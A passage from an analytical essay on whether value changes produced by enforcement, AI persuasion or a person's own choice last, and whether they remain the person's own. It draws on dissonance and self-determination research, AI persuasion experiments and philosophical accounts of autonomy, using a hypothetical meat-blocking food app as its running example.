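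This study tests enforcement better than asking people's opinion while a rule is still in force, and it lasted long enough to show that the effect was more than a passing mood. However, losing interest in one toy is a change of attitude, not necessarily of values.

Giving a second chance only to children who had obeyed could also bias the comparison. If a mild threat fails to stop the children who want the toy most, those children drop out of the mild-threat group, and the rest may have been less interested in the toy from the start. Festinger and Carlsmith raised a similar objection to an earlier experiment by Kelman, in which larger rewards led more people to comply.

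Comparing only the people who complied with each rule can give the wrong idea of which rule had the more lasting effect. Suppose the food app assigns 100 meat eaters to a small surcharge on meat and another 100 to a total block. The surcharge stops 40 people buying meat, and the block stops all 100. Six months after the app removes both, 30 people in the surcharge group and 40 in the block group are still not buying it. Among people who had complied, the surcharge looks far more durable, with 75% still avoiding meat compared with 40% after the block, even though the block left more people not buying meat. The surcharge's percentage may be higher only because the people who gave up meat over a small charge were the ones who cared least about eating it. Researchers should compare everyone they assigned to each group, including people who kept buying meat despite the surcharge.

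### The replication with 4,898 students

Later researchers mostly stopped varying the size of the reward and instead varied whether people felt free to refuse. They reasoned that people who believe they had a choice can't blame the experimenter for what they did, so they have to change their attitude to explain it. Many psychologists came to regard felt choice as essential to this kind of attitude change. If they were right, enforcement that leaves people no choice should have little effect on their attitudes.

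Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Induced compliance means getting people to act against their own opinion, here by writing arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. The researchers told the students that a committee would use the arguments to make its decision.

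The experimenter told one group to write the arguments. The experimenter reminded a second group that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing to do it, and had them sign a form. A third group had the same freedom to refuse but suggested other topics for the university to look into. Most students had given their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week earlier.

After exclusions, mainly of people who had guessed the purpose or would not be at the same university the following year, these were the averages on scales from 1 to 9:

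| Measure | Instructed to argue for the policy | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline | 4.44 | 6.50 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +0.97 | +1.00 | +0.47 |

The reminder clearly made people feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The standardised difference in attitude between the first two groups was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment that the researchers based their design on had reported a difference of 2.40, with ten people in each group. The new result did not vary significantly between laboratories, and it held when the researchers left out people who had refused to write the arguments or had written the wrong kind.

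Students who wrote arguments for the policy ended up about half a point more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else, though on average they remained firmly opposed. This small effect is evidence against the idea that people must feel free before their behaviour can change their attitudes.

The experiment does not show that coercion works as well as choice. Students in the instructed group faced no penalty, and their average answer of 4.44 suggests that many felt they could have declined. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the essay and then explained the experiment, so the half-point shift may have lasted only minutes. Self-determination theory, which holds that people keep up a behaviour longer when they feel it is their own, could still be right about what happens over months.

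The researchers also did not vary the size of a reward or a threat, so they did not directly retest the $1 payment or the forbidden toy. But both of those findings came from small experiments, and the theory behind them has failed its largest test. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) replied to commentaries on the replication by pointing out that many dissonance experiments had too few participants to give reliable results. It would be unwise to base a policy on the claim that mild penalties change attitudes more than heavy ones.

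### Why arguing for a policy changed opinions

Vaidis and colleagues consider several explanations for the half-point shift. The students who argued for the policy reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other topics, as dissonance theory predicts. But if discomfort had driven the change, the most uncomfortable students should have changed the most, and among those who were free to refuse, the students who felt more discomfort were less favourable to the policy afterwards. This result doesn't support the theory, but it doesn't refute it either, because the students who disliked the policy most may have found the task most unpleasant, or changing one's mind may relieve the discomfort.

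Perhaps the students persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise tuition fees may come up with one they had not considered. This explanation doesn't require discomfort, and it fits the finding that it made no difference whether the students felt they had a choice, since people can find a good argument even when they didn't want to look for one.

If self-persuasion is the right explanation, the effect of enforced behaviour on attitudes depends on what it makes people think about. A user whose steak order is blocked may think only about where else to buy steak, and not about animals. An app that made users write a case against eating meat before it released their order would be much closer to the experiment, and might change their attitudes more than a total block.

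People can also resolve a conflict between their values and behaviour in ways that let them keep the behaviour they prefer. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter for psychology students, gives the example of a man who cares about animals but eats meat, and who might convince himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm them. A user whose app blocks meat purchases can resolve the conflict even more easily, by saying that the block is the only reason they aren't eating meat.

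### Resentment and doing the minimum

Enforcement may also make people like the forbidden thing more. Reactance is the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom, for example by wanting an option more once it is taken away. Vaidis and colleagues point out that reactance alone could have produced the classic dissonance result. If being told what to write makes people more hostile to the policy, people who wrote freely will seem more favourable to it by comparison, even if their attitudes have not changed.

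The researchers used the earlier survey to check for this. Support for the policy rose by 0.97 points in the instructed group, so there was no sign of an overall backlash. That is mildly reassuring about polite instructions from a researcher that last five minutes, but someone kept from eating steak for eleven months, despite wanting it, has far more to resent.

A rule can also replace a better motive. Suppose a user planned to cut down to one meat dish a week, and the app then introduces a limit of three. The user may take the limit as a sign that three is acceptable, or feel that the app doesn't trust them, and eat exactly three. Economists call this a hidden cost of control. It is easy to miss because everyone is obeying the rule. To detect it, the company would need a comparison group with no limit, and check whether people who would have eaten less than the limit were now eating more.

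Reactance and lost goodwill can both outlast the rule. If users come out of a year-long block more attached to meat than a control group that never faced one, the company will have made the value it wanted to encourage less common.

### Compulsion that lasts for years

We can learn little from a five-minute essay about the effects of rules that people live under for decades. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* responds to the failed replication with evidence from outside the laboratory, including research on military conscription and fraternity hazing. Conscription is useful to study because it is real compulsion with serious consequences. But conscripts also make new friends, learn skills, get used to obeying orders, and spend months hearing why their service matters. If former conscripts value the army more than other people do, compulsion is only one possible cause.

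The same difficulty affects any attempt to learn from laws and political systems. Same-sex marriage laws, for example, may change people's attitudes, or legislators may pass them because attitudes are already changing. To separate the two, researchers can compare places that changed the law at different times and check whether support was already rising faster in the places that acted first. Even a clear jump in support after the law would be weak evidence about the effects of forced behaviour, because a marriage law doesn't make most people do anything. It permits some couples to marry and shows everyone else that the state approves. People may also change their minds because a colleague marries and they see no harm come of it.

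East Germany comes closer to enforcement, since its government controlled schools, newspapers and employment for four decades until reunification in 1990. If people who grew up there still expect more from the state than West Germans of the same age, the old system may have shaped their values. They may also expect more because they live in a poorer region and have more to gain from state support, or because they remember services that they valued at the time. Comparing people with similar incomes would help test the explanation based on poverty, but not the one based on memory. If any gap closes among people who lived under both systems, they have changed their minds, whereas if it closes only as older people die, individuals have kept their values.

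School reforms offer a cleaner comparison. When a government such as China's introduces new textbooks in different provinces in different years, students of almost the same age learn from different books for reasons unrelated to their opinions. A later difference between them would be good evidence that the books mattered. But compulsory schooling forces students to attend and to give the expected answers in exams, while the books try to convince them, so any lasting effect is an effect of persuasion on people who could not leave.

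Coercive persuasion of prisoners is the extreme case, because captors can combine punishment, isolation and constant argument. If Kelman was right that the converted prisoners in Communist China depended on outside support for their new beliefs, release should be the decisive test. A prisoner who goes home to old friends and a free press loses that support, and should abandon the beliefs unless they have since become connected to something the prisoner cares about. A prisoner who returns to a community that shares the captors' politics may keep the beliefs indefinitely, but this would reflect the community's support and would not show how deeply the prisoner holds them.

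### When the enforcer is an AI system

Software already enforces rules on many people. Automated moderation removes posts, and algorithmic management (software that assigns, times and scores work) penalises drivers and warehouse staff who fall behind. Researchers have to observe the same people without these systems to find out whether their attitudes have changed. They could look at what people post on a site without automated moderation, or how drivers treat customers once nobody is scoring them.

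Older findings about enforcement, including those from the forbidden-toy research, may not apply well to such systems. A child left alone with a forbidden toy can reach for it at any moment, so holding back is the child's own behaviour. An app that rejects every meat order leaves the user nothing to resist. If dissonance theory is right, the user then has no behaviour of their own to explain, and a perfect block should change attitudes less than an imperfect one. The user might still stop wanting meat because it is out of reach, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

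Human enforcers also get tired, look away and make exceptions. A teenager whose parents forbid meat finds out what they really think of the rule when they first eat at a friend's house. Software can apply the same rule to every food order at every hour, and people under such constant enforcement don't get to practise choosing for themselves.

The effect of enforcing a behaviour more widely is harder to predict. If one app blocks meat purchases, its users can still go to a butcher, so the block may not change what they eat. If every shop and restaurant used the same system, the block would start to resemble a political regime. Cooks would forget how to prepare meat, children would grow up without tasting it, and people who disliked the rule would rarely meet anyone living differently. Attitudes could then change for reasons that an experiment on a single user would not reveal.

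Software may also have no visible person behind it. Kelman's identification depends on a relationship that someone wants to keep, and few people want one with a payment system. Users might resent an impersonal block less than a manager's instruction, much as they accept that a shop has closed, or they might resent it more because they have nobody to argue with. An AI assistant that refuses the purchase in a friendly voice and explains its reasons would be different, since it would be persuading and enforcing at the same time.

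The food company could separate some of these effects by randomly assigning users to no restriction, a small surcharge, a total block, or a total block with an assistant that argues for it. After six months it would remove every restriction and stop the arguments. It would then follow every assigned user, including those who deleted the app in the first week, because the people who hate a block most are the most likely to leave. It would need to know what users eat outside the app, since some may have kept buying steak elsewhere. It would also have to ask users separately about meat and about the rule, because a person can lose the taste for steak and still be angry about how it happened.

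## Whether changes people choose for themselves last longer

When the food app blocks meat, its users stop buying meat but gain no reason of their own to keep avoiding it. Someone who asks the assistant for help in becoming vegetarian already has such a reason. An influential psychological theory predicts that this person will avoid meat for longer, but the evidence for this prediction is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests.

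### From outside pressure to accepted reasons

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that the type of motivation a person has generally matters more than the amount. Deci and Ryan (2008) distinguish autonomous motivation, in which people act with a full sense of choice, from controlled motivation, in which they feel pressure from forces outside themselves. The theory places people's reasons on a scale between these extremes:

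| Type of reason | What moves the person | Why a user might avoid meat |
|---|---|---|
| External | Pressure or rewards from others | The app charges extra for it |
| Introjected | Guilt, pride or the wish for approval | They would be ashamed to be seen ordering steak |
| Identified | The result matters to them | They want to protect their heart |
| Integrated | The behaviour fits their identity and core values | They see themselves as someone who doesn't harm animals |
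| Intrinsic | They enjoy the activity itself | They love cooking vegetables |

External and introjected reasons count as controlled, and the other three as autonomous. Acting on introjected reasons is easy to mistake for free choice because nobody else needs to apply pressure. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a student who works hard without anyone forcing her, but dutifully and without feeling that she is doing it for herself.

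Changes people choose for themselves should last longer because their reasons for changing don't depend on outside pressure. A surcharge stops working when the app removes it, but a user who wants to protect their heart still has that reason at any restaurant. A default is harder to place on the scale, since someone who accepts whatever appears first may have no particular reason for eating it.

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in philosophy. Psychologists measure autonomous motivation by asking people why they do something, and a user the assistant had deceived about meat could sincerely answer that they were acting on their own values.

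### What happened after health programmes ended

Ng, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts*, pooled 184 data sets to examine whether behaviour change lasts better when patients are autonomously motivated. But most of the data did not come from experiments, so people who were already likely to succeed may simply have felt more motivated.

*A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020), a later review, included only experiments and combined 73 studies with 30,088 participants. The programmes tried to support autonomous motivation, for example by training health workers to acknowledge patients' feelings, explain the reasons for advice and offer choices. Most of the studies looked at physical activity, and some looked at diet or smoking.

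Programmes designed to support people's own motivation had an average effect on health behaviour of 0.45 standard deviations when they ended, based on 49 studies. At the last follow-up, between one week and 30 months later, the average effect was 0.28, based on 28 studies. This suggests that the effects can continue after a programme ends, but the share that lasts can't be calculated from these two averages, because many of the studies behind the first had no follow-up.

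It is less clear that motivation was the reason. Programmes that raised autonomous motivation more also tended to have larger effects on behaviour, when they ended and at follow-up, but this pattern appeared only after the researchers removed one unusual study. The pattern also concerns the size of the later effect, not the share of the original effect that remained. Programmes that offered choices did no better than those that didn't. Expressing confidence that the person could succeed was the technique most clearly linked to larger effects at follow-up.

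There are also signs that the average effects are too high. Studies without proper randomisation found larger effects on behaviour at the end of the programmes, and small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Deci and Ryan co-wrote the review. *Self-determination theory interventions versus usual care in people with diabetes*, a separate review, found a gain in autonomous motivation of 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7 at the end of treatment, but rated the evidence as very low certainty.

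Most importantly for the comparison with AI persuasion, these experiments varied how supportive the programmes were, not who chose the change.

### An app for changing one's personality

*Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a smartphone coaching app called PEACH with 1,523 adults. Only people who were motivated to change a personality trait could join, according to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024). Each participant chose one of nine goals, such as becoming more conscientious or more extraverted. For three months, a chatbot contacted them twice a day with information, tasks, feedback and encouragement.

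The researchers randomly assigned some participants to wait a month before starting. People who received the coaching reported greater changes than those who were waiting. Participants who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), and those who wanted less of one reported a similar decrease (d = −0.58). Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (d = 0.35), but the decreases they reported were not statistically significant. Both participants and observers still reported changes three months after the coaching ended.

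The randomised comparison lasted only a month, because the waiting group then received the coaching too. There was no untreated group for comparison during the rest of the programme or the follow-up. Part of the lasting change could therefore be regression to the mean, since people may decide to become more organised after an unusually chaotic month.

In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2024), only 552 people, or 36%, completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching. At the three-month follow-up 437 remained, and at one year only 157. Those who answered after a year had been more conscientious and agreeable from the start than those who didn't. The changes still appeared to hold at one year, but people whose old habits had returned may have been less inclined to reply.

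Olaru and colleagues also found that the changes were narrower than the traits themselves. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported being much more sociable, but not more assertive or energetic. In this more detailed analysis of the three most popular goals, the changes observers reported were generally small and not significant.

PEACH offers some evidence that people can change in a direction they have chosen and keep the change for several months. But it doesn't show that the change lasted because they chose the direction, because participants also had three months of practice. Allemand and colleagues found that weeks in which people reported more insight, practice and use of their strengths tended to precede weeks in which they were more extraverted and emotionally stable. Personality traits also differ from values, since a person can become more organised without caring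 any more about order.

### Confronting people with their own values

In experiments around 1970, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change university students' values directly. He asked them to rank 18 values, including freedom and equality. He then showed some of them that students at their university typically ranked freedom near the top and equality much lower, and suggested that those students cared more about their own freedom than other people's. Participants who noticed the same pattern in their own rankings might become dissatisfied with themselves and resolve the conflict by giving equality more weight. A control group only ranked the values.

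More than a year later, the students Rokeach had confronted still ranked equality higher than they had before, relative to the control group. They were also more likely to respond when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wrote to them months after the session. Because the letter did not come from Rokeach, their responses are harder to explain as an attempt to please him.

In 1979, Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube adapted the method for a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*. The local stations of all three main US networks showed it at the same time in one part of Washington state, while a similar city nearby did not receive it. Viewers came to rank the targeted values higher, and those who watched without interruption later gave more money to related causes than non-viewers did. Some of that difference may have existed beforehand, because people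 chose whether to watch a programme about values.

These studies tested values more directly than most research on AI persuasion, and over a longer period. But the students did not set out to care more about equality. Rokeach chose which conflict to show them and told them what it meant. He could have used the same rankings to suggest that they were neglecting family security.

### Persuading oneself

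Self-persuasion, or coming up with one's own reasons for a view, may explain why students who wrote arguments for a policy became slightly more favourable to it. It could also make a change last longer, because people may find their own reasons more convincing, remember them better and argue against them less. In a 1967 experiment by the psychologist William Watts, some students wrote an argument for a position and others read one. Both groups changed their opinions by about the same amount at first, but six weeks later the writers had kept more of the change. Studies that measure opinions only on the same day may therefore miss an advantage of self-persuasion.

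Deep canvassing uses a similar idea on the doorstep. Canvassers ask voters about their own experiences, listen without judging them and share stories in return. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this in Miami in a study published in 2016. 56 canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes, in which they encouraged voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to connect it with the experiences of transgender people. A control group talked about recycling. Among the 501 voters who came to the door, the conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

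In later experiments with 6,869 voters, Kalla and Broockman compared different versions of the conversation. Arguments alone did not change attitudes to immigrants, but adding a non-judgemental exchange of stories had a small effect (0.08 standard deviations) that lasted at least four months. In further experiments, hearing about another person's experience seemed to be enough, and asking voters to recall a similar experience of their own had no consistent extra benefit. If so, deep canvassing may work less by self-persuasion than it first appears to.

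### A chatbot that asks instead of arguing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared self-persuasion with ordinary arguments in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into school. The AI model GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing opinion in one of four ways:

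- a single message with general arguments
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn conversation based on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change.

The control groups read or talked about board games. In the motivational interviews, the researchers told the AI to help people convince themselves of the position it had been assigned, without introducing any new arguments.

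Motivational interviewing, which Argyle and colleagues expected to work best, was often the weakest and least consistent of the four methods, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The other three methods changed attitudes by similar amounts, so neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation clearly improved on one general message. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points.

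Drawing out people's own reasons therefore didn't work better in the short term, at least for opinions they had not asked to change. Counsellors often use motivational interviewing with people who already have mixed feelings, such as smokers who would like to quit. Someone who firmly wants less immigration may have few reasons to want more, which would leave a chatbot little to draw out. And if AI persuades largely by supplying information, as the experiments on political opinions suggest, a chatbot that isn't allowed to supply any loses its main advantage.

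But the researchers measured attitudes only right after the conversation, so the experiments can't show which method's effects last longest. If arguments moved people by 4 points and 40% of that remained after a month, the remaining change would be 1.6 points. A reflective conversation that moved them by only 2 points would then have the larger effect if the whole change lasted.

### Who decides where the reflection leads

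The chatbot in Mahjabin and Baten's experiment on intellectual humility also relied on questions. Its effect showed no detectable decay after two weeks, although the data could not rule out a loss of nearly half. In three stages of about four minutes each, participants first explained intellectual humility in their own words, then applied it to particular situations, and finally gave their own examples. The AI gave short replies, each ending with a single open question.

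People responded unevenly to the conversation. About 14.5% of the treated group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group. The experiment can't show that the questions caused the improvement, because the conversation also taught people what intellectual humility was and why it might be useful.

Participants supplied many of the examples, but they did not choose the goal. The researchers had instructed the AI to "promote intellectual humility" and to keep the conversation on that subject. Nobody had to want to become humbler to take part. By contrast, PEACH's chatbot told people what to practise but let them choose what they were practising for. Whether people choose a change and whether they supply the reasons for it are separate matters:

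| Study | Who chose the direction | Who supplied the reasons or examples | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality app | Participants | Participants and the app | 1 year after the coaching |
| Rokeach's students | Researcher | Mainly the researcher, using students' rankings | More than a year |
| Deep canvassing | Campaigners | Canvassers and voters | 3 to 4 months |
| Motivational interviewing by AI | Researchers | Participants | Straight after |
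| Intellectual humility | Researchers | Participants and the AI | 2 weeks |

Of these, only the personality app study tested a change people had chosen for themselves. The others used people's own experiences or values to lead them towards a change someone else had chosen. A food assistant could do the same by letting the user supply every reason but controlling which reasons came up. For example, it could ask only questions such as "When did you last feel sorry for an animal?" and never ask what the user enjoys about a family barbecue.

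### The selection problem

The simplest test of whether chosen changes last longer could mislead, because people who choose to change differ from people who need persuading. If a study compared people who gave up meat by choice with people an assistant had talked into it, those differences alone could account for any gap in how many were still avoiding meat a year later.

Suppose there are two kinds of users. Eager users who stop eating meat have a 70% chance of still avoiding it a year later, and reluctant users have a 20% chance. Suppose also that it makes no difference whether they chose to stop or the assistant persuaded them. If 80 of 100 people who chose to stop are eager, the number still avoiding meat will be:

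80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2 = 60

If only 10 of 100 people whom the assistant persuaded are eager, the number will be:

10 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.2 = 25

Chosen change looks more than twice as durable, even though choosing had no effect on anyone. Comparing eager users only with other eager users would remove this bias, but researchers can't measure eagerness directly. They can adjust for age, diet and stated motivation, but not for everything that makes someone ready to change, such as a partner who is already vegetarian. People also tend to choose changes that suit their circumstances and start when they have time, whereas an assistant may raise the subject while they are moving house.

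Memory can make the difference look even larger. Someone who decides to give up meat but is eating it again within a few days may not remember this as a change. If researchers recruit people who say they "chose to become vegetarian", they will miss many of the choices that failed.

### Comparing chosen change with AI persuasion

None of the experiments above randomly assigned similar people to either a change they could choose or AI persuasion and then followed both groups. The claim that voluntary changes last longer than those caused by AI persuasion is therefore based mainly on self-determination theory and on comparisons between very different studies.

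Those comparisons can't show whether choosing a change makes it last longer, because the interventions also differed in length. PEACH aimed for about 180 contacts with each person over three months, whereas the conversations about conspiracy theories lasted around eight minutes. If a change lasts longer after 180 contacts, the reason may be repetition more than choice. The conspiracy study also found little or no detectable fading after two months, even though the participants had not asked anyone to talk them out of their beliefs, so a change can last at least that long without being chosen.

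A fair test has to deal with the fact that researchers can randomise whether people get a choice, but not what they want. The food company could run one like this:

1. Ask everyone which of several changes they would most like help with, such as eating less meat, saving money or sleeping better, or whether they would prefer no change.
2. Randomly assign everyone to one of four groups. The first can choose any of the changes and receives coaching for it. The second receives the same coaching to eat less meat, whatever they said they wanted. The third has conversations in which the assistant argues for eating less meat. The fourth talks to it about something unrelated.
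3. Give every group the same number of conversations of the same length, then stop them all.
4. Measure what people eat and what they value after one, three and twelve months, and include everyone originally assigned, even those who quit.

The most informative comparison is among people who said at the start that they wanted to eat less meat. Chance will have decided which of them were free to choose the coaching and which received it without a choice, so a later difference between the two groups would be evidence that having the choice mattered. Comparing people assigned to coaching with those who heard arguments would show whether the effects of practical help last longer than those of persuasion. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a doubly randomised preference trial, to separate the benefit of choosing a treatment from the effect of being the kind of patient who chooses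 it.

If willing people avoided meat for just as long when the company assigned them the coaching as when they chose it, choice would have added little, and chosen changes would probably seem to last longer because of the kind of people who make them. The trial would be less informative about people who never wanted to eat less meat, because the company could coach them or argue with them but could not find out how long the change would have lasted if they had chosen it.

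## When a changed value is still the person's own

A trial can measure how long each kind of change lasts, but not whether the new value is the person's own. That depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers have proposed several tests that give conflicting answers.

To compare the tests, suppose the four histories end the same way. After a year, all four users of the food app think it is wrong to kill animals for food and say they are glad to think so.

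- The persuaded user heard the assistant's arguments and found them convincing.
- The default user ate whatever the app showed first, and after some months began to find meat unpleasant and then wrong.
- The blocked user craved steak for weeks, then stopped wanting it and started saying that meat was wrong.
- The self-directed user had decided to care more about animals and asked the assistant for help.

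There is little evidence that defaults or blocks often change values this much. But if everyone ends up with the same view, any difference in the verdicts on whether it is their own must come from how they reached it or how it fits with the rest of what they think and want.

### Frankfurt: wanting to have the desire

People have desires about their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be free of that craving is a second-order desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) focused mainly on one kind of second-order desire, which he called a second-order volition. This is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that she understands her patients better, without wanting the craving to make her take it. Her desire to feel the craving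 is a second-order desire, but it is not a second-order volition.

Frankfurt compared three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so when he gives in, a desire he has disowned moves him. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt concluded that the willing addict has made the desire his own and so takes the drug of his own free will, even though he can't resist it.

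Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers also use his idea as a test of autonomy:

1. Find the desire that moves the person to act.
2. Ask whether they want that desire to move them.
3. Check that they aren't seriously divided about it.

All four users pass, because each is glad to be moved by concern for animals. How they came to feel that way makes no difference. A user who now finds meat disgusting, but wishes they could enjoy the family roast again, would fail. Like the unwilling addict, they act on a feeling they would rather not have.

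Blocking someone from doing what they want does not in itself make them fail this test. Frankfurt distinguished between being free to do what you want and being free to have the will you want. A user who is blocked from buying steak, but still wants it and is content to want it, has lost only the first kind of freedom. Their values are as much their own as before.

### Watson: judging that it is good

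Watson (1975) argued in *Free Agency* that what matters is what a person values, which may differ from what they want. He described a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good about doing this, so he wants to do it but doesn't value it.

For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that they would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. People act freely when these values determine what they do. The test therefore goes like this:

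1. Ask the person, when they are calm, what they think is worth doing and why.
2. Check whether the new behaviour follows from that answer.
3. Check whether those judgements are what actually moves them.

Describing a feeling in moral language isn't enough to make it one of the person's values. Watson gave the example of someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong. They may feel strongly averse to it even though they see no justification for staying married. That aversion comes from their upbringing and isn't a value they hold.

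The default user may be in the same position. They have acquired a value if they can explain what is wrong with killing animals and would defend that view to a farmer. If they can only say that meat now seems nasty, they have acquired a distaste that they describe in moral terms. The same test applies to the blocked user.

The persuaded user passes if they can still defend the view once the conversation is over. Watson pointed out that some desires make something seem worthwhile only while they last. A user who thinks meat is wrong only while the assistant is describing a slaughterhouse hasn't changed their values. The self-directed user passes most easily, since they started by judging what was worth caring about.

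Both tests may require too close a match between what people approve of and what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that people can act against their own better judgement and still be in charge of what they do. For example, a vegetarian who gives in and eats a bacon sandwich has still chosen to eat it, even if they regret it.

### The regress objection

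A second-order desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as the person's own view. Watson pointed out that someone might not care which of their second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins. Adding higher-order desires only adds more desires to the conflict. If a third-order desire has to settle which second-order desire counts, then a fourth-order desire has to settle which third-order desire counts, and so on without end.

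Frankfurt had anticipated this. He argued that a decisive commitment ends the series, because someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work has no further question to answer. Watson replied that this either stops the series arbitrarily or shows that commitment is what matters. If it is, people can commit directly to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary. He thought this was closer to how people usually decide, since they ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires they would like to act on.

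According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later replied that a person needs only to be satisfied with a motive, meaning they feel no restlessness or resistance towards it. This ends the regress without requiring another desire, but it makes the test easier to pass. The default user might feel no resistance only because they have never thought about the motive.

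Watson stopped the regress differently, by arguing that people can reject some of their values only by judging them against others, so nobody can step back from all of them at once. But a considered judgement can still feel foreign to the person who makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't recognise herself in that decision.

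Philosophers still disagree about how serious the regress problem is. *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* defends a theory based on deliberation against the view of Sarah Buss and Peter Railton, who think the regress is a reason to stop explaining autonomy in terms of deliberation or endorsement. In practice, people stop reflecting at some point and feel that they know what they think. It is harder to tell whether a value is their own when somebody else has arranged where they stop.

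### The manipulation objection

Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully about her life for years and values many things more than philosophy. Their dean tries to persuade Beth to be more like Ann. When that fails, he secretly has brainwashers erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

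Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's and Watson's, look only at how a person's desires, judgements and actions fit together at a given time. Since Beth now matches Ann in these respects, such accounts have to treat Beth's new values as just as much her own as Ann's are. Most people find this hard to accept, because the brainwashing that gave Beth her new values also produced the approval that is supposed to make them hers.

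An assistant could do something similar more slowly, encouraging a user over a year to dislike meat, to feel proud of disliking it, and to think of doubts as weakness. The user would then pass Frankfurt's test because of the influence the test was supposed to help them judge.

A stricter test of whether a value is the person's own doesn't help if it still ignores how the value was formed. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) considered accounts that require all of a person's desires, standards and principles to fit together, even across their whole life. He objected that a manipulator could make an entire life coherent, just as they could a single set of desires.

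Defenders of structural accounts can accept the uncomfortable verdict. Frankfurt considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately made addicted, and suggested that both people could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully, but not solely, responsible for turning on the light. On this view, we can blame the dean for what he did to Beth and still say that her values are now her own.

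This reply rightly separates whether someone owns a value from whether another person did wrong in giving it to them. But it gives Beth no grounds for saying she has lost something of her own. Anyone who thinks Beth has lost something needs to look at how her values arose.

### Dworkin: independent reflection

Gerald Dworkin added a condition about history. As Vice (1999) reports in *Personal Autonomy*, he required two things:

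1. Authenticity: the person identifies with the value after reflecting on it critically.
2. Procedural independence: nothing has influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to the person.

Beth meets the first condition but fails the second, because the brainwashing shaped the reflection that now approves of her values.

The self-directed user meets both conditions, and so does the persuaded user if the assistant gave an honest account of the evidence. If the assistant hid every opposing study, it distorted the reflection their approval depends on. The default mainly affected what its user ordered, so it may not have affected their later reflection. The blocked user is harder to judge. If they came to approve of avoiding meat because approving was less painful than missing steak, the block influenced their reflection as well as their diet.

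Teaching someone logic and hypnotising them both change how they reflect, but only hypnosis seems to threaten their autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very difficult to separate acceptable from unacceptable influences on reflection without relying on the idea of autonomy that the test is meant to explain. Vice also argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous.

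### Christman: learning how the value arose

Christman tried to avoid this problem by asking what the person would think of their own history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the three conditions in Christman's original test:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. Their lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
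3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Beth fails, because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them. The blocked user probably fails too, because they hated the block while it was changing them and would not have been happy to learn that it would also change what they wanted.

Christman later moved the question from the past to the present. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he asks whether the person would now feel deeply alienated from the value if they learned how they came to have it. Alienation is stronger than mixed feelings, because the person feels held back by the value, as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects.

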